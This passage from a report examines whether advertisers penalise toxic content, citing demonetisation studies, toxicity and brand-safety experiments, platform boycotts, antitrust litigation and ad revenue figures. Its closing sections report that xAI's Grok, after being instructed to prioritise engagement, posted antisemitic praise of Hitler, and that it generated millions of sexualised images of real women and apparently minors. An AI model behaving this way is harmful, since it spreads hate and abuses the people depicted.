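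Losing ads matters less to a creator who has other income. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) compared 479 far-right and anti-feminist channels with other channels that started in the same year, covered similar subjects and had similar numbers of videos and views. The study looked for links and cryptocurrency addresses in video descriptions, using data collected in 2019.

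| Source of outside income | Far-right and anti-feminist channels | Comparison channels |
|---|---|---|
| Any source | 68% | 56% |
| Donations through services such as Patreon | 48% | 28% |
| The channel's own products | 17% | 11% |
| Cryptocurrency donations | 11% | 2% |

The two groups used affiliate links at similar rates, so the largest differences were in money that came directly from the audience, with no brand that might object to the content.

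Suppose a creator earns $400 a month from YouTube ads and $600 from donations. Demonetisation cuts this creator's income by 40%, while a creator who relies only on ads loses everything. If more provocative videos then raise the first creator's donations above $1,000, that creator earns more than before. Hua and colleagues argue that demonetisation may therefore do little to discourage such videos, and may even push creators towards pleasing a small, committed audience.

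Of the 479 channels, 97 linked to Patreon, and the median lifetime income from those links was $5,540. At the upper end, the anti-feminist channel Honey Badger Radio earned over $260,000 in six years, or about $43,000 a year. Outside income could sustain a few channels without ads, but the median amount would not support a full-time creator. Hua and colleagues could not confirm that every link belonged to the channel that posted it, and they did not know what the channels earned from ads.

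Their findings seem to conflict with the study by Bertaglia and colleagues, in which videos with more toxic comments had fewer monetisation cues. This may be because the two studies measured different kinds of hostility, since hostile videos can have friendly comments.

The two studies also made different comparisons, so their results could both be correct. Suppose videos average one link on ordinary channels, three on controversial channels with mild comments, and two on controversial channels with hostile comments. Hua and colleagues would find more links on controversial channels than on ordinary ones. Bertaglia and colleagues, whose 20 channels were all controversial, would find fewer links where comments were more toxic.

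Ballard and colleagues found a similar pattern among conspiracy channels. Conspiracy videos were 2.3 times as likely as mainstream ones to use at least one source of outside income. But conspiracy channels that appeared to be demonetised used nearly every source less than those with ads. The main exception was BitChute, a video site with looser rules, which 22% of the demonetised channels linked to.

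This is evidence against the idea that creators seek outside income mainly because they have lost their ads. It is not conclusive, because the researchers compared different channels instead of following the same ones before and after demonetisation. Another explanation is that other companies had also excluded these creators. Patreon, PayPal and Amazon had all acted against the QAnon conspiracy movement or its merchandise. Demonetisation may therefore penalise creators more when payment services and shops also refuse them than when fans can still pay them directly.

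## Experiments on toxic content, ad exposure and harm to brands

Researchers have to randomly change what people see to learn how a platform's income would change if the same people saw less abuse, because knowing which videos carry ads doesn't show this. In the most direct experiment of this kind, people who saw fewer toxic posts also saw fewer ads. This weakens the hope that toxicity costs platforms money, unless cleaner feeds also raise the price of each ad.

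Any penalty for toxic chatbot outputs depends on advertisers, who worry that appearing near offensive content damages their brands. Experiments support this worry when people notice the placement or hear about it. There is less evidence that people punish a brand simply because its ad ran near something offensive.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues studied 742 people who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2022. Most came through ads on Twitter (now X) that did not mention toxicity. The extension recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After the first two weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them for six weeks, without telling them, and hid nothing from the other 351.

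A classifier scored each post or comment by other users from 0 to 1, the estimated share of human raters who would call the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything above 0.3, usually within half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. This removed 6.6% of the content and cut the average toxicity of what users saw by 73%. The platforms could not detect the hiding, and they kept offering these users as much toxic content as before.

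The researchers compared each group's change from its starting level. For example, if the control group went from 9 Facebook ads a day to 8.5 and the group with hidden posts went from 9 to 6.2, the estimated effect would be −2.8 − (−0.5) = −2.3 ads a day. The table gives the actual estimates per person per day, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Average | Effect of hiding toxic content | 95% interval | Relative change |
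|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, minutes | 14.3 | −1.3 | −2.1 to −0.5 | −9% |
| Facebook, ads shown | 8.6 | −2.3 | −3.1 to −1.5 | −27% |
| Facebook, ad clicks | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | −19% |
| Twitter, minutes | 23.8 | −0.4 | −2.3 to +1.6 | −1% |
| Twitter, ads shown | 9.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 to +0.1 | −6% |
| Twitter, ad clicks | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 | −20% |
| YouTube, minutes | 9.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 to −0.1 | −7% |
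| YouTube, visits | 4.1 | −0.9 | −1.6 to −0.1 | −22% |

On Facebook, the number of ads fell much more than the time people spent there. Facebook places ads between the posts in its feed, and people scrolled through about a quarter fewer posts. The ad count includes any ads that the extension hid, so the drop reflects less scrolling. The share of ads that people clicked showed no clear change on either platform, which suggests that clicks fell because people saw fewer ads. The click figures are rough, because the researchers inferred a click whenever someone left for an outside website soon after seeing an ad.

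On YouTube, the extension hid only comments, and the researchers did not measure ads because the ads there run as video. With those comments hidden, people made fewer visits and spent less time on the site. The YouTube regression by Bertaglia and colleagues could not show whether quarrels in the comments bring viewers back, but this experiment suggests that they do, to a small extent.

The researchers also combined time, content seen, reactions, ads and other measures into one engagement index. Hiding toxic content lowered this index by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms (95% interval 0.034 to 0.074). If engagement followed a bell curve, that would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. For YouTube alone, the estimated fall was 0.015 standard deviations (0.003 to 0.027). On a narrower index the researchers had specified in advance, the estimated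 YouTube effect was 0.010 and could easily be zero.

These intervals may be too narrow. When the researchers used a more cautious method that treats each person's days as related, the overall fall in the index was significant only at the 10% level, although the Facebook result was still significant at 5%. In their May 2026 revision of the paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report less time spent and fewer ads seen.

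Removing any 7% of a personalised feed might also make it duller. The researchers found that the mix of topics barely changed, which makes it less likely that people lost interest because a favourite subject had disappeared. They did not include a third group for whom the extension hid the same number of harmless posts, which would have tested this directly.

### What the missing ads are worth

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated a loss of $440 across all users from the missing ads, using average 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand ads on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. A Facebook user whose toxic content was hidden for six weeks saw about 96 fewer ads, worth about 65 cents.

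This calculation holds prices fixed, and that is the main gap in the experiment. The hiding took place in 391 browsers, so no advertiser knew about it or could bid more for the cleaner feeds. If Facebook itself removed the toxic posts, advertisers might pay more. To make up for a 27% fall in ads shown, the price would have to rise by:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.27) − 1 ≈ 37%

For Facebook ads, the required rise is between about 20% and 57% (95% interval). On Twitter, a rise of about 6% would be enough. Nobody has measured whether advertisers would pay this much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say causal evidence on how advertisers respond is lacking, but they suspect from anecdotal evidence that the response is small.

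Google reports a premium of over 35% for its most restricted YouTube inventory, but this does not establish whether advertisers would penalise toxic chatbot outputs. The premium probably depends on mild videos being scarce, and it would shrink if a platform made all its content mild.

People whose feeds had toxic content removed spent 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms in total, but 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic content alone may therefore lose much of this time to its rivals. If every platform did the same, people would have fewer alternatives, and each platform would probably lose less time.

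The experiment cannot show all the long-term effects. The sample did not include people who had already left these platforms because of abuse, so the experiment misses any who might return to a less toxic platform. The participants were heavy desktop users, and the effect on engagement was larger among those who had seen more toxic content beforehand. The average toxicity of posts written by the treated group also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so a platform-wide clean-up could reduce toxicity further over time.

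### Why people open threads they dislike

The same researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 American adults to find out why toxic posts hold people's attention. They told participants that one of them would be paid to copy out 100 social media posts. For practice, each participant copied two posts. The second was either a hateful or profane post or a milder version of such a post.

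The hateful post expressed hatred of Black people, and its milder version replaced "Blacks" with "Mondays". The profane post used an expletive to call someone a moron, while its milder version called them "very misguided". Participants could click to open three comments underneath, which took time and earned them nothing. The comments were the same under the toxic and milder versions.

On average, 34% of participants opened the comments. The toxic versions raised that share by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 9.0), or 18% of the average. The hateful post raised it by 9.4 points. Profanity raised it by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance, although the effect was larger among participants who passed all the comprehension checks.

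Participants also stated the lowest payment they would accept for copying 100 posts. The average was $13.61, and those who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more. This result is fragile because it is no longer significant when participants from a pilot study are excluded. Profanity made almost no difference to the payment. People rated the practice posts as less entertaining when one was hateful (24 out of 100, against 35 for the milder version) but slightly more entertaining when one was profane (39 against 34).

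People can therefore be curious about something they don't enjoy. A system that counts clicks would treat the hateful post as a success, even though participants found it unpleasant. If this pattern held more widely, ad rules would be strictest on the content that adds most to engagement, because they are harder on hate than on swearing. But the experiment used only one post of each kind, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds more widely.

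### Learning that a brand funds misinformation

How much advertisers will pay to keep their ads away from objectionable content should depend partly on whether customers punish them for appearing beside it. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examines this for websites that publish misinformation. Like conspiracy videos, these sites are not necessarily toxic, but ads on them also support content that customers may object to.

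In slides on this research, Ahmad and colleagues reported that ads supported 74% of the misinformation sites in their 2019 to 2021 data, and that 55% of the most active advertisers had ads on such sites. Stanford HAI's *Digital advertisers often fund misinformation unwittingly* attributes this partly to automated buying, which gives advertisers little information about the websites' content.

The researchers measured the backlash by telling people that a company had advertised on a misinformation website and offering them a gift voucher for that company. Many rejected the offer, according to Scimex's *Advertisers may be inadvertently funding misinformation*. Demand fell by 13%, according to NewsGuard's *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024). NewsGuard supplied some of the website data and has a commercial interest in the subject.

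Turning down a voucher is better evidence than a survey answer because it means giving up something of value. But NewsGuard misleadingly describes the fall as occurring when a brand's ads appear on these sites. The people in the experiment reacted to learning that the company had advertised there, not to seeing an ad beside a false story. A reader who scrolls past the same ad may never think about who is paying for the site.

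### Seeing an ad in a bad place

Grewal, Vana and Stephen (2025), in *Brands in Unsafe Places*, compared seeing a bad ad placement with reading about one. They used a real 2018 incident in which an ad for Nissan and a Disney film ran during a YouTube video of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Some participants saw a screenshot of the ad in the video, others only read about the incident, and a control group saw the ad without the video.

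Participants then rated Nissan from 1 to 7 on statements such as whether they would consider buying from it. The researchers ran similar tests with other brands and content. If a score in the table's third column is lower than the one in the fourth, the placement hurt the brand.

| Ad | Content | Rating with this content | Rating in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional clothing brand | Facebook item on the health effects of vaping | 3.78 | 4.25 (no item) |
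| AT&T | Twitter post about recent antisemitism | 3.90 | 4.80 (post about Hanukkah) |
| Nissan and Disney | Duke video, seen in a screenshot | 3.70 | 4.58 (ad alone) |
| Nissan and Disney | Duke video, described in words | 3.73 | 4.58 (ad alone) |
| Nissan and Disney | Sombre video about racism in medicine | 4.47 | 4.49 (ad alone) |

Reading about the Duke video lowered Nissan's rating as much as seeing the ad in it did, by about 0.9 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. In a separate test, the video about racism in medicine upset people but did not lower Nissan's rating. Viewers therefore seem to distinguish painful subjects from content they find offensive, which a keyword filter often fails to do.

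The match between brand and content can also matter. A video about cannabis lowered ratings of a fictional family restaurant from 4.69 to 4.25. When the researchers presented the restaurant as a place for late-night snacks and recreational smokers, its rating hardly changed. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant for trust but not for ratings.

Grewal and colleagues argue that bad placements hurt brands by reducing trust. Ratings and trust fell together, but participants answered the trust question alongside the other questions about the brand, so a close link between them is not surprising. The experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards and did not record purchases.

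The researchers looked for longer-lasting effects in 6.7 million tweets about 86 brands, posted in the week before and the week after a publicised incident. The average tone, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell by 0.003 to 0.011, depending on the length of the comparison. Expressions of trust also fell, but the drop was no longer detectable when the comparison covered a full week. Even these small changes may overstate the harm, because tweets that only report the incident will contain words such as "Nazi", which would lower the average even if nobody had changed their opinion of the brand.

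### Ads before controversial videos

Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018), in *Brand safety*, found no such harm in a laboratory test. Each of 200 people in Chicago and Austin watched eight short videos, with a seven-second ad before each one. The videos were neutral, violent, sexual or about the terrorist group ISIS. After all eight, participants answered questions about the ads and brands.

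| Measure | Neutral | Violent | Sexual | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the brand (1–6) | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Intention to buy | 37.7% | 33.5% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Recognised the brand | 70.0% | 64.3% | 66.8% | 63.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The lower intention to buy after violent videos came closest (p = 0.07), so a small effect is possible. But attitudes to brands were, if anything, slightly better when the ad came before an extremist video. The test detected differences between the ads themselves on all of these measures, so it was sensitive enough to find some effects.

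One explanation is that ads shown before a video are over by the time the unpleasant part starts. In earlier studies that Bellman and colleagues cite, violent and sexual television programmes did make people worse at remembering ads shown in the breaks. Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer, so a user may already have read something offensive when the ad loads. The results for ads before videos are therefore less reassuring for chatbots.

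The two sets of experiments also directed people's attention differently. Grewal and colleagues asked participants to study a screenshot and then judge the brand in it, which made the pairing hard to miss. In the laboratory, people watched videos that researchers had obviously chosen, so they had little reason to blame a brand for appearing before one of them. Also, half of the extremist clips were news coverage from CNN or Al Jazeera, which many advertisers would consider acceptable.

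Later evidence on ads before videos is worse for brands. Grewal and colleagues cite *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media* (Lee, Kim and Lim, 2021) as showing that such ads can lead people to hold the brand responsible and make them less willing to recommend it. Lee and colleagues prevented participants from skipping the material, which may have made the pairing more noticeable than it would be at home. The harm from ordinary viewing could therefore be close to zero, or small and hard to detect.

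### Abusive comments under an ad

Park and De Freitas (2026), in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, tested whether brands benefit from hiding harmful comments under their own ads. They worked with BrandBastion, which sells comment moderation. Two of the tests are valuable because they recorded what real customers did, but neither is conclusive.

In the first study, a money-transfer company advertised on Trustpilot for five months without automated moderation and then for five months with it. The share of clicks that led to a completed registration rose from 1.67% to 1.94%. With millions of clicks, this increase is far larger than chance would produce, but anything else that changed between the two periods could also explain it.

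The second test ran matching campaigns of moderated and unmoderated ads at the same time on Facebook and Instagram, with about $10,000 spent on each version. The moderated ads led to 22 purchases and the unmoderated ones to 15. If each purchase had been equally likely to come from either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The unmoderated ads reached almost 490,000 people but received only 31 comments, so few of those people can have read an abusive comment.

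Online experiments with a fictional hair dryer brand gave clearer results. Park and De Freitas asked American women to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to click "Shop now". In the largest test, with 2,485 participants, the average was 46.9 when the brand had hidden profane attacks on itself and 34.1 when the attacks were visible.

This large difference is weak evidence about adjacency, because a comment attacking the hair dryer's maker might put people off by criticising the brand, even if it is politely worded. Another test used explicit comments unrelated to the brand, which is closer to an ad appearing near ordinary toxicity. Hiding them raised the average from 49.6 to 53.3, an increase less than a third as large as the earlier difference.

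Customers can also object to moderation. When a notice revealed that the brand had hidden attacks on itself, willingness to click was 37.5, compared with 45.2 when the attacks stayed visible. A notice that it had hidden unrelated explicit comments did not cause a similar backlash. People seem to accept a company removing general abuse more readily than removing criticism of itself, even when that criticism is abusive.

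### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest much greater harm than most of these experiments do. According to AdExchanger, the advertising agency Hearts & Science found that 51% of respondents would hesitate to buy from a brand whose ad ran beside dubious content, and that 70% would not recommend or buy from a brand in a bad placement. Demand fell by 13% in the experiment where Ahmad and colleagues told people about a company's ads and offered them a real voucher. Bellman and colleagues found no clear fall in their laboratory test, where people simply watched ads before videos.

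These figures cover different content and different outcomes, so the gaps between them are only approximate, but the pattern is plausible. In a survey, researchers tell people that the placement is bad and ask them to imagine their response, and people can disapprove without giving anything up. In everyday life, they would have to notice the ad, connect it with the content, blame the brand and remember all this when shopping.

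Industry research includes experiments as well as opinion surveys. The brand-safety company CHEQ worked with the advertising firms Magna and IPG Media Lab on *The Brand Safety Effect*, which randomly assigned people to see ads for BMW and Hulu alongside safe or unsafe content. A control group saw public service ads. The study found that unsafe content had a significant negative effect on brands, according to MarTech's *Study confirms brands’ worst fears about unsafe content*.

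Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, whoever paid for it. But CHEQ sells protection against the harm it was measuring, and the partners chose the content and questions. In an article on Velocitize, someone at CHEQ writes that the study began when a man asked whether bad placements really did damage, "or are we just being hysterical". The writer realised that nobody had properly measured the damage, although companies were already selling protection against it.

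Academic research also has commercial sponsors, which for the work by Bellman and colleagues included Google and television networks. Google benefits if advertisers stop worrying about YouTube, but the networks compete with YouTube for advertising and would benefit from the opposite result.

In *The Proximity Effect* (2022), an industry test by Magna and Channel Factory, viewers rated videos about skin conditions as more entertaining than other content that did not suit the brand, yet brands advertising beside the skin-condition videos suffered more. If that result is reliable, content that an audience enjoys can still be a poor place for an ad.

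### Whether advertisers fear harm or publicity

Advertisers' caution does not closely follow measured harm. They often fail to avoid placements that damage their brands, and often reject placements that do not. Most of the decision-makers whom Ahmad and colleagues studied did not know that their companies' ads appeared on misinformation sites, although they strongly preferred to avoid such sites. Park and De Freitas cite an estimate that only about 5% of brands pay for dedicated tools to manage the comments under their ads.

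Many advertisers avoid content that may not harm them. Digiday's *Advertisers often avoid hard news* found mixed evidence for avoiding serious news, and the video about racism in medicine did not hurt Nissan in the test by Grewal and colleagues. A negative setting can even help a brand. In an experiment described in University of Georgia's *Making the best of bad vibes*, people were twice as likely to choose a vitamin brand whose ad had appeared beside a negative image. The effect was the opposite for a social media app.

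The tools that advertisers use also differ in what they class as unsafe. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) describes one article that Oracle classed as unsafe because of crime, IAS as unsafe with a low risk of violence, and DoubleVerify as safe. Whether the article lost ads would depend on which company an advertiser had hired, even though its effect on readers was the same.

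Fear of publicity explains this behaviour better than harm to the people who see the ad. Bellman and colleagues make a similar distinction, suggesting that a news report about a brand funding extremists could do damage even if the ad itself did not. This fear can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows:

expected harm = viewers × harm per viewer + chance of publicity × people who hear × harm per person who hears

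Suppose 10,000 people see an ad in a hateful video, and a news story about it would reach 5 million. If hearing about the placement harms the brand as much per person as seeing it, as in the Nissan test, publicity is the greater risk whenever the chance of such a story exceeds 10,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 0.2%. Seeing the ad may do less harm than it did in that test, because most viewers pay less attention than people studying a screenshot, and publicity would then account for even more of the total harm.

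Usually only the user sees an ad shown with a chatbot's answer. A brand therefore has little to lose from a single abusive answer that stays private, but could lose much more if the user posts a screenshot that shows its ad. Advertisers' pressure on the chatbot's operator would then depend more on how often toxic answers become public than on how often the chatbot gives them.

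## When advertisers left: YouTube, Facebook, X and Grok

If advertisers worry most about publicity, they should leave a platform when journalists or campaigners embarrass them, and the platform's usual level of toxicity should matter less. Large groups of advertisers left YouTube in 2017, Facebook in 2020, and X (formerly Twitter) from 2022 onwards. Google and Facebook kept growing, while X lost more than half of its ad revenue.

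X is also the closest case to an ad-funded chatbot, because its assistant, Grok, answers users publicly in the same feed that carries the ads. Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 and sexualised images in 2026 do not seem to have led to a comparable withdrawal by advertisers. Regulators probably did more than advertisers to change how Grok behaves.

### YouTube in 2017

On 9 February 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for Mercedes-Benz, the supermarket Waitrose and the charity Marie Curie had run on hate groups' videos and helped fund them (Streaming Media, *YouTube Responds to Advertiser Pullout Offers Stronger Controls*). The large withdrawals came in March. The Guardian removed its ads after some appeared beside white nationalist videos, and the BBC and the British government also pulled theirs (Ingram, 2017, *Google Scrambles After British Government, Media Outlets Pull Ads*).

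The American phone companies AT&T and Verizon then stopped buying all Google ads except those in search results. Johnson & Johnson suspended its YouTube ads because they might have appeared on offensive channels, according to Fortune's *Johnson & Johnson Will Also Remove Ads on YouTube* (2017). More brands, including PepsiCo and Starbucks, left after The Wall Street Journal contacted companies whose ads it had found on extremist videos, AdExchanger reported.

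AdExchanger's *J&J Is The Latest Brand To Yank Its Google Ad Spend* noted that ads had appeared beside extremist content for almost as long as automated ad buying had existed. The news coverage had changed, and perhaps so had the political mood in Britain after the Brexit vote, but nothing suggests that YouTube had suddenly become more hateful.

Press reports put Google's possible losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Bangkok Post. Google could absorb that because most of its $79.4 billion in ad revenue in 2016 came from search, as IOL reported, and AT&T and Verizon kept their search ads. A loss of $500 million would have been about 0.5% of the $95.4 billion in Google ad revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2017. Alphabet has never published YouTube's revenue for 2016, so the effect on YouTube alone is unclear.

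Google nevertheless quickly apologised and promised simpler controls for advertisers, as Fortune (2017) reported. YouTube said it would make it harder for creators of hate speech to earn money. These promises concerned who received ad revenue, not which videos YouTube allowed. AT&T stayed away until January 2019, then left again a month later over predatory comments on videos of children.

### The Facebook boycott of July 2020

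The Facebook boycott began when civil rights and internet safety groups, having failed to persuade Facebook to change its policies, asked companies to stop advertising there for a month, according to Fortune (2020). It was not prompted by a discovery about where ads had appeared. More than 1,000 of Facebook's 9 million advertisers publicly joined, as a New York Times article in the NZ Herald reported.

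The public list of boycotters did not reliably show which companies spent less. Another Fortune article (2020) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Pathmatics that some Unilever brands joined but kept buying ads, though fewer than before. Walmart did not join, yet cut its spending by $86,700 a day. Some of these companies may have quietly supported the boycott, while others may have been saving money during the pandemic.

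Pathmatics estimated that the 100 largest advertisers spent $221.4 million on Facebook from 1 to 29 July, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Facebook said that its top 100 advertisers provided about 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the loss:

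16% of revenue × 12% cut ≈ 1.9% of July's revenue

MarTech's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* put the top 100 advertisers' share at only 6%, which would reduce the loss to about 0.7%. Another estimate, reported by Fortune, put the loss at $200 million, just under 1% of Facebook's $21.5 billion revenue from July to September. That revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier and would have been about 23% higher with the missing $200 million.

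Many companies planned to return in August, although Ben & Jerry's and some others extended their boycotts. By early November, Facebook had banned Holocaust denial, photos of people in blackface and posts promoting stereotypes about Jews. The boycott may have contributed to these bans by damaging Facebook's reputation, but the lost revenue was too small and brief to explain them convincingly. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had reportedly told staff that advertisers would return "soon enough".

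### X after the 2022 takeover

Twitter's advertisers began leaving when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and loosened its moderation. The restaurant chain Chipotle said it had paused its ads while it tried to understand the platform's direction under its new leadership, according to Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids*. Pathmatics estimated that about 625 of Twitter's 1,000 largest advertisers had stopped spending there by January 2023.

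According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, more companies paused their ads on X in November 2023 after the watchdog Media Matters reported that major brands' ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. Musk had endorsed an antisemitic post the same week, so it is hard to separate the effect of the ad placements from the effect of his endorsement.

SpaceX, which now owns X, published the best revenue figures in 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. X earned $1.8 billion from ads in 2025, according to *Elon Musk’s Hard Sell to Advertisers Failed to Move the Needle* (2026). The 2021 figure below is from Twitter's annual report, as cited by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). The 2023 and 2024 figures are calculated from reported changes, including a $595 million fall in 2024 described in Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*.

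| Year | Ad revenue | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion | |
| 2023 | About $2.3 billion | 49% lower |
| 2024 | About $1.7 billion | 62% lower |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | 59% lower |

Concern about brand safety probably explains much of this fall. In surveys by the research firm Kantar, the share of marketers who trusted X fell from 22% in 2022 to 12% in 2024, and only 4% thought it was safe for brands, according to PPC Land. But advertisers also care about a platform's audience and whether its ads lead to sales, so the revenue figures cannot show how much of the loss was due to content.

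Some advertisers have returned to X, including Chipotle, which was advertising there again by January 2026. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* reported that X's ad revenue rose by $116 million in 2025, but that is only about 4% of what X had lost between 2021 and 2024. The advertisers' return is also weak evidence that brands consider X safe, because companies have faced political pressure to spend money there, according to The Media Leader.

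X lost a far larger share of its ad revenue than Google or Facebook, but it made few concessions on content. Musk hired Linda Yaccarino, a former head of advertising at NBCUniversal, to win brands back. But he also publicly told companies that had stopped advertising to "go fuck yourself", and X later sued some of them. A controlling owner who is willing to lose money can therefore resist advertiser pressure that would worry most companies.

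X also sells subscriptions, but these have not made up for the lost ad revenue. X and Grok together had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, according to Social Media Today, and fewer than 1% of X's users paid for its Premium service. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that X and xAI, Grok's developer, together earned $818 million from all sources in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone had earned in the quarter before Musk took over.

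### Legal limits on joint action

In the United States, advertisers and their agencies now face greater legal risk if they coordinate. In August 2024, X filed an antitrust suit over an alleged boycott organised through GARM, the industry's brand-safety alliance. Two days later, before any judge had considered X's claims, GARM announced that it would close because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

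X lost in the trial court on 26 March 2026, when Judge Jane Boyle dismissed its claims against the WFA, GARM's founder, and companies including Mars, Shell and Lego. A company that sues under US antitrust law has to show "antitrust injury", meaning a loss caused by reduced competition and not just by customers leaving because they dislike its product. Boyle ruled that X had not shown this, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026).

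The WFA settled in July 2026, although it had won. It agreed not to bring back GARM or set up anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). X is still pursuing its case against the advertisers in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The US Justice Department backed X's appeal in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). In November, the brands asked the court to leave the dismissal in place, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

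The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, filed a neutral brief in the appeal. The brief takes no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition, but argues that courts should settle that question before considering antitrust injury. The Fifth Circuit could therefore correct Boyle's reasoning without deciding that the advertisers had done anything wrong. The video site Rumble brought a similar suit against the WFA and others. The Texas court dismissed it partly because it had no jurisdiction over them, as JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reported.

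The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has had more success than X. It made the 2025 merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic conditional on limits to how they place clients' ads. Omnicom may not use broad lists of publishers to include or avoid, according to Marketing Dive. It also may not refuse to place ads because a publisher fails to meet an outside group's standards of journalistic ethics.

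In April 2026, the FTC announced similar settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It alleged that the largest agencies had colluded since 2018, through GARM and another trade group, to impose common brand-safety standards, especially on "misinformation". Havas settled in June. Courts have since approved all four orders, so the six largest agency groups are now all under such limits, according to the FTC.

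These orders do not establish that shared brand-safety standards are illegal. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026) states that Havas settled without a trial and without admitting the allegations. For ten years, Havas may not agree with rival agencies to restrict ad buying from a publisher because of its news or political commentary. It also may not choose publishers for its clients based on political views, including judgments that something is misinformation.

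An individual advertiser can still avoid whatever it likes. For example, it can tell Havas to keep its ads off a list of political sites, but Havas may not offer that list to another client. A small company that once relied on its agency's standard list might now have to make its own, and many probably won't bother. *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the order will discourage agencies from lawful work and that advertisers may lose the most.

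The Havas order could also apply to AI assistants, because it covers any seller of ad space, including apps. Agencies could probably steer clients away from a chatbot that produces obscene images, since obscenity is not a political view. They would have less freedom to do so if a chatbot promoted extreme political opinions, even hateful ones, unless a client asked them to avoid such content.

Watchdogs, whose reports supply much of the publicity that advertisers fear, have faced legal pressure too. The FTC demanded internal records from Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index as part of its boycott investigation. All three sued, calling the demands retaliation for protected speech, and the FTC withdrew them in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

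X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), claiming that its reports had driven advertisers away. The Knight First Amendment Institute says a court dismissed the suit as an attempt to punish criticism. Appeal judges sounded sceptical of X's case at a hearing in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

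On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and limited Grok's replies the same day. It later said that, for 16 hours, a code change had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X's users. The change included instructions to keep replies engaging and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI said Grok had expressed unethical opinions to engage the user.

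xAI acted too quickly for lost ad revenue to have forced the change, although it may have feared such a loss. Yaccarino announced the next day that she was leaving, but did not link her decision to the posts. No wave of withdrawals like those of 2017 or 2023 followed, and X's ad revenue for the whole year rose by about 7%. Some brands may have cut their spending quietly, but not by enough to prevent that growth.

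In August 2025, Musk told advertisers that X would let them pay to appear in Grok's answers, which would help cover its computing costs. If a user asked how to fix a problem, for instance, the answer could include an ad for a product that solves it. Musk made this offer only a month after Grok's antisemitic posts, so he evidently thought companies would still want to advertise in its answers.

It is unclear how much these ads have earned. Digital Applied suggested that the $116 million in SpaceX's accounts was probably revenue from Grok ads. Techdirt read it as the increase in X's total ad revenue, which is more plausible because an increase of that size matches the reported growth of about 7%.

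### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or without clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports a broader count of about 3 million images in 12 days, including 23,000 that probably showed minors.

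Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world had objected by 6 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X urgently. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps were still available when X announced its main restrictions.

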